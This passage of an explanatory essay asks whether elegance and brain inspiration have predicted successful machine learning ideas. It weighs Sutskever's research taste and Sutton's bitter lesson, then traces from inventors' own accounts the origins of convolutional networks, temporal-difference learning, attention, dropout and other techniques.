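# How well elegance and brain inspiration have predicted which machine learning ideas succeed

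## The heuristics, the bitter lesson, and how to score them

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve from data instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers have many more ideas than they can test at full size, so they have to guess which ones deserve the effort. Some guess by taste, favouring ideas that are simple or beautiful, or that resemble something the brain does.

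Ilya Sutskever described this taste unusually explicitly in November 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, and he co-wrote the papers on the language model GPT-3 and on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the present boom. When Patel asked him what research taste is, Sutskever answered only for himself and acknowledged that other people work differently. He said he looks for "beauty, simplicity, elegance, correct inspiration from the brain", all present at once. The more fully an idea has these qualities, the more confident he is in his "top-down belief", a conviction that something like it has to work.

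A top-down belief gives researchers a reason to keep debugging when an experiment fails. The experiment may have failed because the idea is wrong or because the code has a bug, and they often can't tell which. Researchers who always trust the data will abandon some correct ideas because of bugs.

Sutskever combines two heuristics here, though a researcher can use either without the other. The *elegance heuristic* is to expect an idea to work because it is simple, unified or mathematically beautiful. The *brain-inspiration heuristic* is to expect an idea to work because the brain appears to do something similar. Both imply that such ideas are more likely to succeed than others, even if the people using them don't put it that way. If elegant ideas succeed no more often than inelegant ones, an idea's elegance is no reason to keep looking for a bug when an experiment fails.

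Sutskever's examples all come from the brain. He thinks its folds probably don't matter and its neurons do, because there are so many of them and because it "kind of feels right". His other examples are a local rule for changing the connections between neurons, the distributed representation (a concept stored as a pattern across many units, with no single unit devoted to it), and the principle that a network should learn from experience because brains do. Most of these ideas had already worked by 2025, so they are poor evidence that his taste can predict which ideas will succeed. The word "correct" is also a problem, because if somebody copies a feature of the brain and the copy fails, it is always possible to say afterwards that they copied the wrong feature.

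### Networks, training and fair tests

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the output to the units in the next layer. A large language model has billions of weights or more. Before training, the weights are random, so the network's output is useless.

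Training adjusts the network's weights. The program runs an example through the network and computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output was. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text, and the loss measures how poorly the model predicted each next word or word fragment. Backpropagation then uses the chain rule of calculus to work backwards from the output, layer by layer, and find how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The optimizer, a rule for updating the weights, uses this information to move each one a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats these steps many times. The local rule on Sutskever's list differs from backpropagation because it would change a connection using only what is happening at its two ends, without carrying information back from the output.

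Researchers compare finished systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. To test whether one part of a system matters, they run an ablation, which means removing or replacing that part, leaving the rest alone, and measuring again. To test whether a new method beats an old one, they need a matched baseline, which means giving the old method the same data, tuning effort and compute (the amount of calculation spent on training or running a model), but too often the old method gets less.

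AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, but several papers proposed replacements that would reportedly reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested AdamW against ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, tuning each optimizer separately. Many of the earlier papers had borrowed the same training recipe for their AdamW baseline. Changing only the learning rate (the size of each update) in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million weights. A claimed twofold gain could therefore come entirely from a badly tuned baseline. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup from the best ones shrank to about 1.1 times at the largest model size.

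In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that much of this fading with scale came from poorly chosen settings on the larger models. They worked out how the learning rate and a related setting should change as a network gets wider and deeper. With those rules, three of the new optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million weights up to 1.4 billion. In an ablation that replaced the rules with conventional settings, the gain quickly disappeared as the models grew. The earlier figure of 1.1 does not flatly contradict these results, because it comes from models trained on eight times the amount of data usually considered optimal. Still, the measured gain from this family of optimizers went from twofold to almost nothing and then to 40% because of how carefully people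 tuned them and the baseline, with hardly any change to the optimizers themselves.

The reason small errors matter so much lies in the scaling law, a fitted curve showing how a model's loss falls as its size, data or compute grows. For compute the curve has roughly the form

L ∝ C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and α is the exponent that sets how fast the loss falls. For language models, estimates of α go as low as 0.05. At that value, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3.4%. Turn this round and a small difference in loss stands for a large difference in compute: Qiu and colleagues equate a 2% change in loss with a 40% change in compute, using a linear approximation (the full formula puts a 2% reduction nearer 50%). A speedup of 1.4 times is then worth a little under 2% of loss. Slightly careless tuning can create an advantage of that size or wipe it out.

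### The bitter lesson

The main rival to both heuristics comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

His explanation rests mostly on the price of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. A researcher with a project of a few years treats the available computers as fixed, so almost the only way to do better is to build in human knowledge of the problem. But over a slightly longer period than a typical project, far more computation becomes available. The hand-built knowledge then gets in the way, because it tends to complicate a method and make it harder to run at scale.

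Sutton offers four cases. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding how people understand the game. Go followed the same course about twenty years later, when the winning programs combined search with self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself. In speech recognition, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Hidden Markov models, a statistical method that did much more computation, beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation. In computer vision, researchers used to write programs that looked for edges, cylinder-like shapes or other features they had designed. Sutton reports that the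 field has discarded all of this for neural networks that keep only "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

He draws a general pattern from these examples. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps at first and satisfies them. Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach of scaling up search and learning. He also argues that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, so people should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries, and should build in only the methods by which a system can discover such things for itself.

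Sutton likes simple methods but distrusts simple pictures of the world that researchers build into them. In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, a September 2025 conversation with Patel, he recalled that researchers once called search and learning "weak methods", because they used only general principles, and called the knowledge-based methods strong. He said that the weak methods had won and that he had always been rooting for "the simple basic principles". One learning rule applied to everything and a network whose layout respects some mathematical symmetry are both elegant. Someone who believes the bitter lesson should bet on the learning rule and, at least in the long run, against the symmetric network.

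Sutton and Sutskever also disagree less about the brain than they seem to, because Sutton objects to building in "how we think we think", which is introspection, while Sutskever takes the idea of neurons from anatomy.

The vision case fits the bitter lesson less well than the other three. Convolution slides the same small filter over every part of an image, which assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. An assumption like this, which makes a model prefer some solutions before it has seen any data, is called an inductive bias. People built this one in by hand, and by Sutton's own account it remained in use.

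How much the lesson rules out depends on how one reads it. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) distinguished a hard reading, that scale is all you need, from a soft reading, that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation. The soft reading is the one worth testing, because Rogers doubts that many language researchers are seriously committed to the hard one, and it is difficult to find in Sutton's text, where he argues for search and learning and not merely for bigger machines.

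Even the soft reading has a gap, which Rogers identifies by asking whose knowledge is at issue. Sutton wrote about the knowledge of the researchers who design a system. A language model's designers may put in very little about grammar or the world, but its training text consists entirely of human knowledge. A chess or Go program can generate unlimited data by playing and choose which positions to explore, and all of the information is equally reliable, but people have to write text before a model can learn from it. Rogers thinks text generated by another model still depends on people, because that model learned from them. In the longer version of her argument, on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, she compares carefully selecting training data for particular benchmarks to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, since developers now gather hundreds of examples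 of each pattern instead. Her claim covers domains where human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to capture, and she allows that physics and abstract logic may be more like Go.

Sutton has raised much the same doubt. In the September 2025 interview he called it "an interesting question" whether large language models are a case of the bitter lesson at all, since they use massive computation but also incorporate a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which he said would be another instance of the lesson. Patel objected that one could start from a language model and add learning from experience on top. Sutton replied that in every earlier case one could also have started with human knowledge, and that in practice this had always turned out badly. He suggested that people may get locked into the approach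 they began with, but acknowledged that this was speculation. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from experience, and regards language models as roughly a quarter of intelligence.

Many people, as Patel pointed out, cite the success of language models as a vindication of "The Bitter Lesson", but Sutton would also cite their replacement as a vindication. Nobody can score the lesson as a prediction if its supporters count both outcomes in its favor. The elegance and brain-inspiration heuristics have the same weakness whenever their supporters decide afterwards which ideas were truly elegant or which borrowings from the brain were correct.

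### Rules for scoring

The remedy is to classify each idea before looking at its result. An idea counts toward a heuristic's record only if someone championed it on that ground before anyone knew the outcome. A resemblance to the brain that someone notices ten years after a method succeeds doesn't count. The same standard applies to the bitter lesson, so someone must have backed the method in advance because they expected it to improve with more compute. An idea can count toward more than one record. For example, a simple learning rule that its inventor took from neuroscience and expected to scale would count toward all three.

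Each idea then receives one of four outcomes:

- it is in use in leading models now;
- it was once useful, and researchers have since dropped it or absorbed it into something else;
- it is useful in a niche;
- it was not adopted.

Hidden Markov models are a clear example of an idea that was once useful. They took over speech recognition and were the best method available for years, so they were not a plain failure. But deep learning later replaced them, so a researcher who had bet on them as the permanent answer would have been wrong.

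The optimizer dispute shows that adoption is an imperfect measure of merit. Teams sometimes pass over a good method because the first people to try it at scale used the wrong settings. A comparison with a matched baseline, where one exists, is better evidence of an idea's merit than adoption is.

Scoring a heuristic requires counting failures as well as successes. Suppose four out of a list of ten great successes in machine learning drew on the brain. To judge whether brain inspiration predicts success, we would also need to know how many failures drew on the brain, and the base rate, which is the share of all proposed ideas that succeed, whatever their motive.

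Take an invented field with 100 ideas, of which 10 succeed. Twenty of the 100 are brain-inspired, and 4 of those 20 succeed.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Other | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The likelihood ratio measures how much more common a feature is among successful ideas than among failed ones. Here 4 of the 10 successes are brain-inspired, against 16 of the 90 failures, so the ratio is

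(4/10) / (16/90) = 2.25.

A ratio of 1 would mean that the feature carries no information. The ratio is applied by multiplying it by the odds of success. Before anyone knows where an idea came from, those odds are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by 2.25 gives 1 to 4, so learning that an idea was inspired by the brain raises its chance of success from 10% to 20%. This matches the table, where 4 of the 20 brain-inspired ideas succeeded.

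Slightly more than doubling the odds of success is a real advantage for someone deciding what to try next. It is much weaker support for a belief that is supposed to persist despite contrary experiments, since four out of five brain-inspired ideas in this field still fail. The ratio is also sensitive to individual cases. It would have been about 1.8 if one of the four brain-inspired successes had failed, and about 1.3 if two had.

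All of this assumes a complete list of failures, and nobody has one. Successful ideas end up in textbooks. Failed ideas mostly end up in old conference proceedings, or on a hard drive. The same invented field looks very different to observers with different gaps in their memory:

| What the observer has to go on | Brain-inspired share of successes | Brain-inspired share of failures | Likelihood ratio | Apparent base rate | Apparent success rate of brain-inspired ideas |
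|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full record | 4 of 10 | 16 of 90 | 2.25 | 10% | 20% |
| Half of each group's failures forgotten | 4 of 10 | 8 of 45 | 2.25 | 18% | 33% |
| 12 brain-inspired failures forgotten | 4 of 10 | 4 of 78 | 7.8 | 11% | 50% |
| 60 other failures forgotten | 4 of 10 | 16 of 30 | 0.75 | 25% | 20% |
| Two other successes relabelled as brain-inspired | 6 of 10 | 16 of 90 | 3.4 | 10% | 27% |

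If people forget all kinds of failures at the same rate, the likelihood ratio doesn't change, but success looks more likely than it was. Forgetting mainly the brain-inspired failures is far more misleading, because it makes a modest advantage look like an even chance of success. A researcher who relied on that record would be much too stubborn. The opposite error can also occur, since people may remember a famous laboratory's grand theory of the brain long after it fails, but forget hundreds of dull failed adjustments. An observer with that record would get a ratio of 0.75 and wrongly conclude that inspiration from the brain does harm. The rule about championing an idea in advance is meant to prevent the relabelling case.

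Sutton wrote the bitter lesson in hindsight too. He bases it on "historical observations" and describes his four cases as some of the most prominent ones. Each comes from a field in which a method that used a lot of computation had already won by 2019. He doesn't list general methods that failed despite using more and more computation, and apart from convolution he says little about human knowledge that lasted. Without those counts, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for the lesson. Sutton told Patel that it is an empirical observation about one period of seventy years and doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next seventy. It can be tested as a forecast only on ideas whose success was still undecided in March 2019. The biggest of those is the large language model, which Sutton hesitates to count as a case of the lesson.

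## Where the successful ideas came from, by their inventors' accounts

What inventors wrote at the time is the best evidence of what they had in mind. They are often franker in later interviews, but by then everyone knows the outcome, and people tend to remember the inspirations that make a good story. The two kinds of evidence conflict for several famous machine learning ideas.

The disagreements matter because researchers dispute how much AI owes to the brain. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) traced deep learning and reinforcement learning to neuroscience, along with attention, dropout and several other techniques. All four writers worked at DeepMind, the AI company Hassabis co-founded. They also wrote that if an algorithm performs poorly but seems central to how the brain works, extra engineering effort on it will probably be worthwhile.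 This is very close to Sutskever's top-down belief. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador and colleagues (2023) called neuroscience an "essential driver" of progress in AI and asked for more investment in research that combines the two fields.

Gershman (2024) reviewed the same history in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* and concluded that the brain had inspired AI researchers only loosely, and that ideas had mostly passed from AI to the study of the brain. The disagreement is partly over definitions, since Hassabis and colleagues count psychology as neuroscience, but mostly over who thought of what, and when.

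### The artificial neuron

The artificial neuron is the clearest example of an idea inspired by the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described an idealised nerve cell that fires when enough of its inputs are active, and showed that networks of such cells can compute logical functions. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described a network whose connections could learn. Half of the 1943 idea came from logic, but both papers were openly about the nervous system, so the evidence that the brain inspired them doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

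Sutskever drew a more specific inference from the brain, which he described in the 2020 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*. A neuron can fire only about ten times in a tenth of a second, yet people can recognise an object in that time. He reasoned that a network of about ten layers should be able to do it too, if someone could train one. He said he became convinced in 2010, when James Martens trained a ten-layer network from scratch with a new optimizer. AlexNet's success two years later supported his view.

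This may be the best example of a researcher reasoning from the brain to a correct prediction, although Sutskever told the story eight years after the result. Geoffrey Hinton, his doctoral supervisor and co-author on AlexNet, partly corroborates it in an interview for Tom Mitchell's podcast Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here? Hinton remembers that Sutskever was sure backpropagation would win the ImageNet image-recognition contest and pushed for the project, but doesn't mention the ten-layer argument. Sutskever thought such successes were rare. He spoke of "a very small number of examples" and named only the neuron and the convolutional network. He thought the ideas behind deep learning had existed for years, but the field had lacked data, compute and the conviction to put them together.

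### Convolutional networks

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple cells, responded to light in one part of the visual field, and often only to a bar at a certain angle. They later described complex cells, which responded to such a bar anywhere within a small area, as if each pooled signals from several simple cells. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into a network called the neocognitron. It alternated layers modelled on simple cells with layers modelled on complex cells, so later layers responded to larger patterns and were less sensitive to their exact position. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network with a related design to read handwritten digits, and its descendants include AlexNet.

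Fukushima cited the recordings and modelled his units on the cells, so brain inspiration gets credit for predicting this success. But a convolutional layer also assumes that its units are shifted copies of one another. Gershman reread the 1959 paper and found that it contradicted this assumption. Some simple cells had a long narrow centre with wide flanks, others had a large centre with slit-shaped flanks, and many were lopsided. Their receptive fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, a large spread given that the sharpest part of human vision covers about 1 degree. Of the cells that Hubel and Wiesel tested for eye preference, 36 responded to only one eye and nine to either. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel showed that the fields get larger away from the centre of gaze, but Fukushima didn't cite that study.

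The unrealistic assumption, that units detecting the same feature share their weights, was also the most useful one. Because of it, LeCun's 1989 network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 adjustable numbers. A network with fewer adjustable numbers is less prone to overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in its training examples and then doing badly on new ones.

Fukushima's reason for copying the detectors is in the title of his 1980 paper, which describes pattern recognition "unaffected by shift in position". Using the same detector everywhere is the obvious way to achieve that. AlexNet's creators gave a statistical reason in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012), which is that the same kinds of structure can appear anywhere in a photograph. They compared their pooling layers to complex cells but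 didn't use the cortex to justify sharing weights.

The contradiction is a little less stark than Gershman suggests. Hubel and Wiesel called their 1974 paper on field sizes *Uniformity of Monkey Striate Cortex* because they thought each patch of cortex did much the same job on its own part of the scene, though at different scales. A generous reader could see a rough version of weight sharing in that, but only exact copies reduce the number of parameters, and the cortex doesn't have them. Someone who already wanted shift invariance could find support for it in the recordings, but the recordings alone would not have given them a reason to seek it.

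### Temporal-difference learning and experience replay

A program that learns from rewards has to judge how good its situation is long before it knows the final result. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in its general form in 1988, improves each prediction by comparing it with the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the future reward predicted from the current situation s, r is any reward received on the way to the next situation s′, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count less, and α is the learning rate. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error. If the outcome is better than predicted, the error is positive and V(s) goes up.

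Suppose an animal has learned that a bell means food, so V(bell) = 1, and a light now comes on just before the bell. V(light) starts at 0. Moving from light to bell brings no food, so r = 0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and V(light) rises to 0.09. The light gains value only because it predicts the bell. Animals also learn this way, which psychologists call second-order conditioning. Hassabis and colleagues single it out as particularly relevant to the method's origin.

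Sutton and Andrew Barto, his longtime collaborator, knew the animal experiments and built models of them. Gershman compares their 1981 paper on conditioning with a chapter they published in 1990. Both draw on largely the same experiments, but only the later one uses temporal-difference learning. If the experiments were a powerful source of inspiration, he argues, Sutton and Barto should have found the rule by 1981. In the years between, they slowly worked out what problem a learner has to solve, then applied the solution to animal learning. The famous biological evidence came far too late to have inspired the rule. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported that the firing of dopamine neurons resembles the prediction error in the formula.

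Gershman's comparison shows that the animal data were not enough to produce the rule. It doesn't show that Sutton and Barto would have found the rule without those data, because their interest in conditioning may have led them to the right problem. Gershman accepts that animal learning inspired the method, though only weakly. But Sutton and Barto borrowed a fact about behaviour, and nobody in 1988 could have favoured the rule on the grounds that neurons appeared to follow it. The rule therefore counts toward the brain-inspiration heuristic only under the very broad definition that Hassabis and colleagues use.

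Experience replay has a similar history. A program stores its past experiences and trains on random samples of them, so it learns more from each one and avoids the problems caused by training on many near-identical moments in a row. DeepMind used it in the network that learned to play Atari video games. According to Hassabis and colleagues, it was "directly inspired" by theories of memory, especially the theory that the hippocampus stores events quickly and replays them, often during sleep, so that the cortex can learn them slowly. They cite a 1995 paper for that theory, but Long-Ji Lin had already published experience replay in 1992, as a way for robots and other learners to reuse experience that was hard to obtain. DeepMind's first Atari paper, in 2013, credited Lin and explained the technique in engineering terms. The 2015 version in *Nature* called it "biologically inspired". Memory research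 may well have encouraged DeepMind to use replay, but it seems to have been a later reason for adopting an existing technique.

### Attention and the transformer

In 2014 a neural translation system typically used two recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry a running state from each word to the next. One network encoded the source sentence as a single vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that couldn't represent long sentences well. The other generated the translation from that vector.

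Dzmitry Bahdanau devised attention as an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal, and he described how in an email that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published in December 2024. Bahdanau doubted that one vector could hold a whole sentence. He first planned to use two cursors, one moving through the source and one through the translation, but this was too hard to program in the five weeks he had left. He then made the cursors move in step, which sort of worked but seemed inelegant to him. Finally he thought of letting the network learn where to look in the source, an idea he traced partly to translation exercises at school, in which he had looked back and forth between the two texts. It worked on the first try. He called the system RNNSearch, and Bengio added the word "attention" while they were finishing the paper.

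In the Super Data Science Podcast's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho* (2026), Kyunghyun Cho, the second author, recalls the pressure of competing with a Google team led by Sutskever. That team was training a similar system on eight graphics processors, while the Montreal group used one. The Montreal group couldn't win by adding data or compute, so they needed a better algorithm. Cho says he could tell Bahdanau's idea would work when he was halfway through explaining it, and that very few ideas, perhaps no others, had ever struck him that way. Three or four days later, they had confirmed that it worked.

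Neither Bahdanau nor Cho mentions neuroscience. The closest either comes is Bahdanau's memory of moving his eyes, which is introspection, the source of ideas that Sutton trusts least. Their accounts offer more support for elegance, since Bahdanau's dislike of the clumsy version helped lead him to the good one, and Cho's instant confidence is what research taste is supposed to feel like. But both men gave these accounts about a decade after the idea had become famous, and Cho didn't say how often he has felt that way and been wrong.

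*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (September 2014) reported large gains from attention in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones. Attention raised the score from 13.9 to 21.5 for networks trained on sentences of up to 30 words, and from 17.8 to 26.8 for those trained on sentences of up to 50 words. The network with attention trained on the shorter sentences therefore beat the one without it trained on the longer sentences. The baseline wasn't perfectly matched, because the new system also read the source in both directions. Moses, an older statistical system, still scored 33.3. The best attention network narrowly beat it, by 36.2 to 35.6, only after longer training and on sentences without unknown words.

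Three years later a group at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. It removed the recurrent networks and kept the attention, in this form:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The network multiplies each word's vector by learned weights to produce a query, a key and a value. The query represents the kind of information relevant to the word, the key represents the kind of information the word can provide to others, and the value is the information passed on. Q, K and V are tables of these vectors, and d is the length of a query or key. To compute QKᵀ, the network multiplies each query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products, which gives a high score where the two match. The softmax function raises e to the power of each of a word's scores and divides by the total, so the results are positive weights that add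 up to 1. The output for the word is the average of the values, using those weights.

Suppose d = 4 and a word has the query (1, 1, 1, 1). Three words have the keys (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0). Their values are 10, 4 and 0, which are single numbers for simplicity.

| | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query times key | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Divided by √4 = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
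| Weight after softmax | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Value | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The output is 0.665 × 10 + 0.245 × 4 + 0.090 × 0 ≈ 7.6, mostly the first word's value with some of the second's. Without the division by 2, the first word would have had 87% of the weight. As vectors get longer, the raw scores spread out roughly in proportion to √d, so without scaling, softmax would give nearly all the weight to one word. The network would then learn very slowly, because small changes to the scores would hardly change the output.

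In psychology, attention is selective because capacity is limited: a person attends to one thing at the expense of others, partly by choice. Hassabis and colleagues describe image-recognition networks that resemble this, taking a glimpse of one part of a picture and then choosing where to look next. They also list Bahdanau's system as an example of attention turned inward to memory, but the resemblance is weaker because the network gives some weight to every source word at once. In a transformer, every layer does this for every word. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* adds that the calculation is awkward for neurons. Most of a neural network multiplies activity by stored connection strengths, but attention multiplies activity by activity.

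The transformer also dropped recurrence, the more brain-like part of the older systems. Neurons connect in loops, and their ongoing activity carries information about what has just happened, much as a recurrent network's state does. But a recurrent network has to finish one word before it starts the next, so extra processors don't help it much. Cho calls recurrent networks "notoriously difficult to scale" for this reason. A transformer can train on all the words of a passage at once. Resemblance to the brain was a poor predictor of success in this case, which is consistent with the bitter lesson.

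Sutskever made a forecast about transformers on the Lex Fridman Podcast that does support elegance as a predictor. He said that machine learning had a great deal of unity, with two or three very simple principles applying almost everywhere. Vision still used convolutional networks at the time, but he thought it might come to share an architecture with language. He hedged because convolution is so efficient. Google's Vision Transformer began to make the forecast true in October 2020. Sutskever had an advantage over other forecasters, since he co-wrote OpenAI's June 2020 paper on a transformer trained on images.

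### Dropout

Hinton and four students and colleagues, including Sutskever, introduced dropout in 2012 as a way to prevent overfitting. For each training example, the program switches off a new random half of the units in a layer, computes the loss with the remaining units, and uses backpropagation to update only the weights of those units. After training, all the units stay on, but the program halves their outgoing weights, so a unit that would have sent 2 to the next layer when on and 0 when off now always sends the average, 1.

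Because dropout removes units at random, a unit can't rely on particular other units and has to learn something useful alongside many different combinations of them. Dropout also has a neat mathematical interpretation. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ smaller networks, one for each subset of units, and dropout trains a huge sample of them with shared weights. In a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, using all the units with halved weights gives exactly the geometric mean of the smaller networks' predictions, rescaled to add up to 1. Averaging many models was already known to reduce errors, and dropout made it possible with little computation.

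The inventors' accounts of where dropout came from changed over time. The 2012 paper by Hinton and colleagues presents it as a computationally efficient way of averaging models. It mentions biology only in the last paragraph, which notes an "intriguing similarity" to a theory that sex keeps breaking up groups of genes that work well only together, and so favours genes that are useful in many combinations. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014), a longer paper by the same five people, presents the similarity as "a motivation" near the front. It also adds a comparison with conspiracies, saying that ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one that needs fifty people to play their parts.

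In a third version, which Hinton gave on Reddit in August 2016 and the Korean blog post *제프리 힌튼* ("Geoffrey Hinton", 2016) reproduces, the brain came first. In about 2004 the statistician Radford Neal suggested to him that the brain might be big because it was learning many models at once. Hinton thought this wasteful until he realised that each model could be just the set of neurons active at a given moment, which might also explain why random firing was useful. Soon afterwards he noticed that the tellers at his bank kept changing. He guessed that the bank did this to stop them from cooperating in a fraud, and saw that removing random neurons would prevent "conspiracies" in the same way. He tried it "rather sloppily", found it no better than keeping the weights small, and forgot about it. In 2011 he heard a talk in Toronto by Christos Papadimitriou, who had helped develop the theory about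 sex. Hinton recognised the same abstract idea, tried harder, and this time it worked.

Other accounts of where dropout came from are simpler. Hassabis and colleagues say that the random firing of neurons motivated it, but the 2012 paper they cite doesn't mention random firing. The Transmitter credits the failure of synapses, the junctions between neurons. The abstract of one of Hinton's talks, reproduced in insideHPC's *Brains, Sex, and Machine Learning* (2015), instead uses recent results in machine learning to explain why neurons fire at random. The 2016 story may well be accurate, and if it is, the brain deserves part of the credit. But inspiration from the brain didn't keep Hinton working on the idea after it first failed. He dropped a correct idea for seven years because of one careless experiment, which is exactly the mistake that a top-down belief should prevent, and he returned to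 it because of a theory about genes.

Dropout did reduce errors, though some of the 2012 comparisons favored it. On MNIST, a test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best standard network in earlier publications made 160 errors. Dropout reduced that to about 130, and to about 110 when it also removed a fifth of the input pixels. On the speech benchmark TIMIT, the error rate fell from 22.7% to 19.7%, but Hinton and colleagues had picked the architecture that did best with dropout. On ImageNet, it fell from 48.6% to 42.4%, but the network with dropout had two large extra layers, which overfitted badly without it. The fairest test fine-tuned the same five pretrained networks with and without dropout. They made 77 to 83 errors on MNIST with dropout and 88 to 103 without it. For AlexNet, Hinton told *Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?* that dropout helped by about one percent.

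Large language models have mostly stopped using dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the decline from a dropout rate of 50% in 2012 to 10% in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and then to LLaMA in 2023, whose developers reported none. These newer models see most of their training text only once, so they have little opportunity to memorise it. That leaves little overfitting for dropout to prevent, and the noise it adds makes learning harder.

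Nobody had tested this thoroughly until 2025, when Liu and colleagues trained BERT and two sizes of another language model, Pythia, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, in a single pass through the data with different amounts of dropout. Without dropout, the models predicted text better. Pythia also did better on a grammar test, and BERT did better at answering questions and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training, which earlier work had recommended for a different purpose, was also worse than using none. Even the larger Pythia is small by current standards, but developers of much larger models had already chosen not to use dropout.

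Dropout could come back if developers run short of new text and have to train on the same text repeatedly. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) proposed using no dropout in the first pass through the data and more in each later pass. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists tuned dropout among the known remedies for overfitting on repeated text. But a newer method from *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), which selectively drops parts of the input text, beat ordinary dropout on mathematics and programming when data was scarce.

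### Rectified linear units and response normalisation

AlexNet had two smaller components with a biological flavour. One was the rectified linear unit, which passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. In older units, large changes to an already high input hardly changed the output, and learning stalled. Hinton and colleagues gave only engineering reasons for the new unit, chiefly that networks using it train much faster. But the year before, Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio had argued in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that rectified units were also a better model of real neurons, which are inactive much of the time. Brain inspiration therefore gets part of the credit, since this argument came before AlexNet's success. Most current language models use smoother functions derived from the rectified linear unit.

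Local response normalisation came more directly from the brain. It divided each unit's activity by an amount that grew with the activity of units for other features at the same place in the image, so that strong responses suppressed their neighbours. Hinton and colleagues described this as a form of the lateral inhibition found in real neurons, although the choice of neighbouring features was arbitrary. The AlexNet paper credited it with cutting the error by 1.2 percentage points, about as much as Hinton remembers dropout contributing. In 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman trained one of their deeper networks with and without it. The error was 10.5% with normalisation and 10.4% without, and normalisation used more memory and time, so they left it out of their other networks. Researchers soon stopped using it, but in 2017 Hassabis and colleagues still listed this kind of normalisation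 among the features that the best image networks had taken from the brain.

### Boltzmann machines, which seemed too elegant to be wrong

Hinton's own favourite idea in the 1980s was the Boltzmann machine, a network of units that switch on and off at random. It learns by comparing how often two connected units are on together when it is shown data with how often they are on together when it runs freely, and adjusting the connection by the difference. Unlike backpropagation, this rule is local. Hinton and Terry Sejnowski developed it together and found it so elegant that they were "convinced that it had to be how the brain works", Hinton recalled in a December 2024 Nobel Prize interview (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*).

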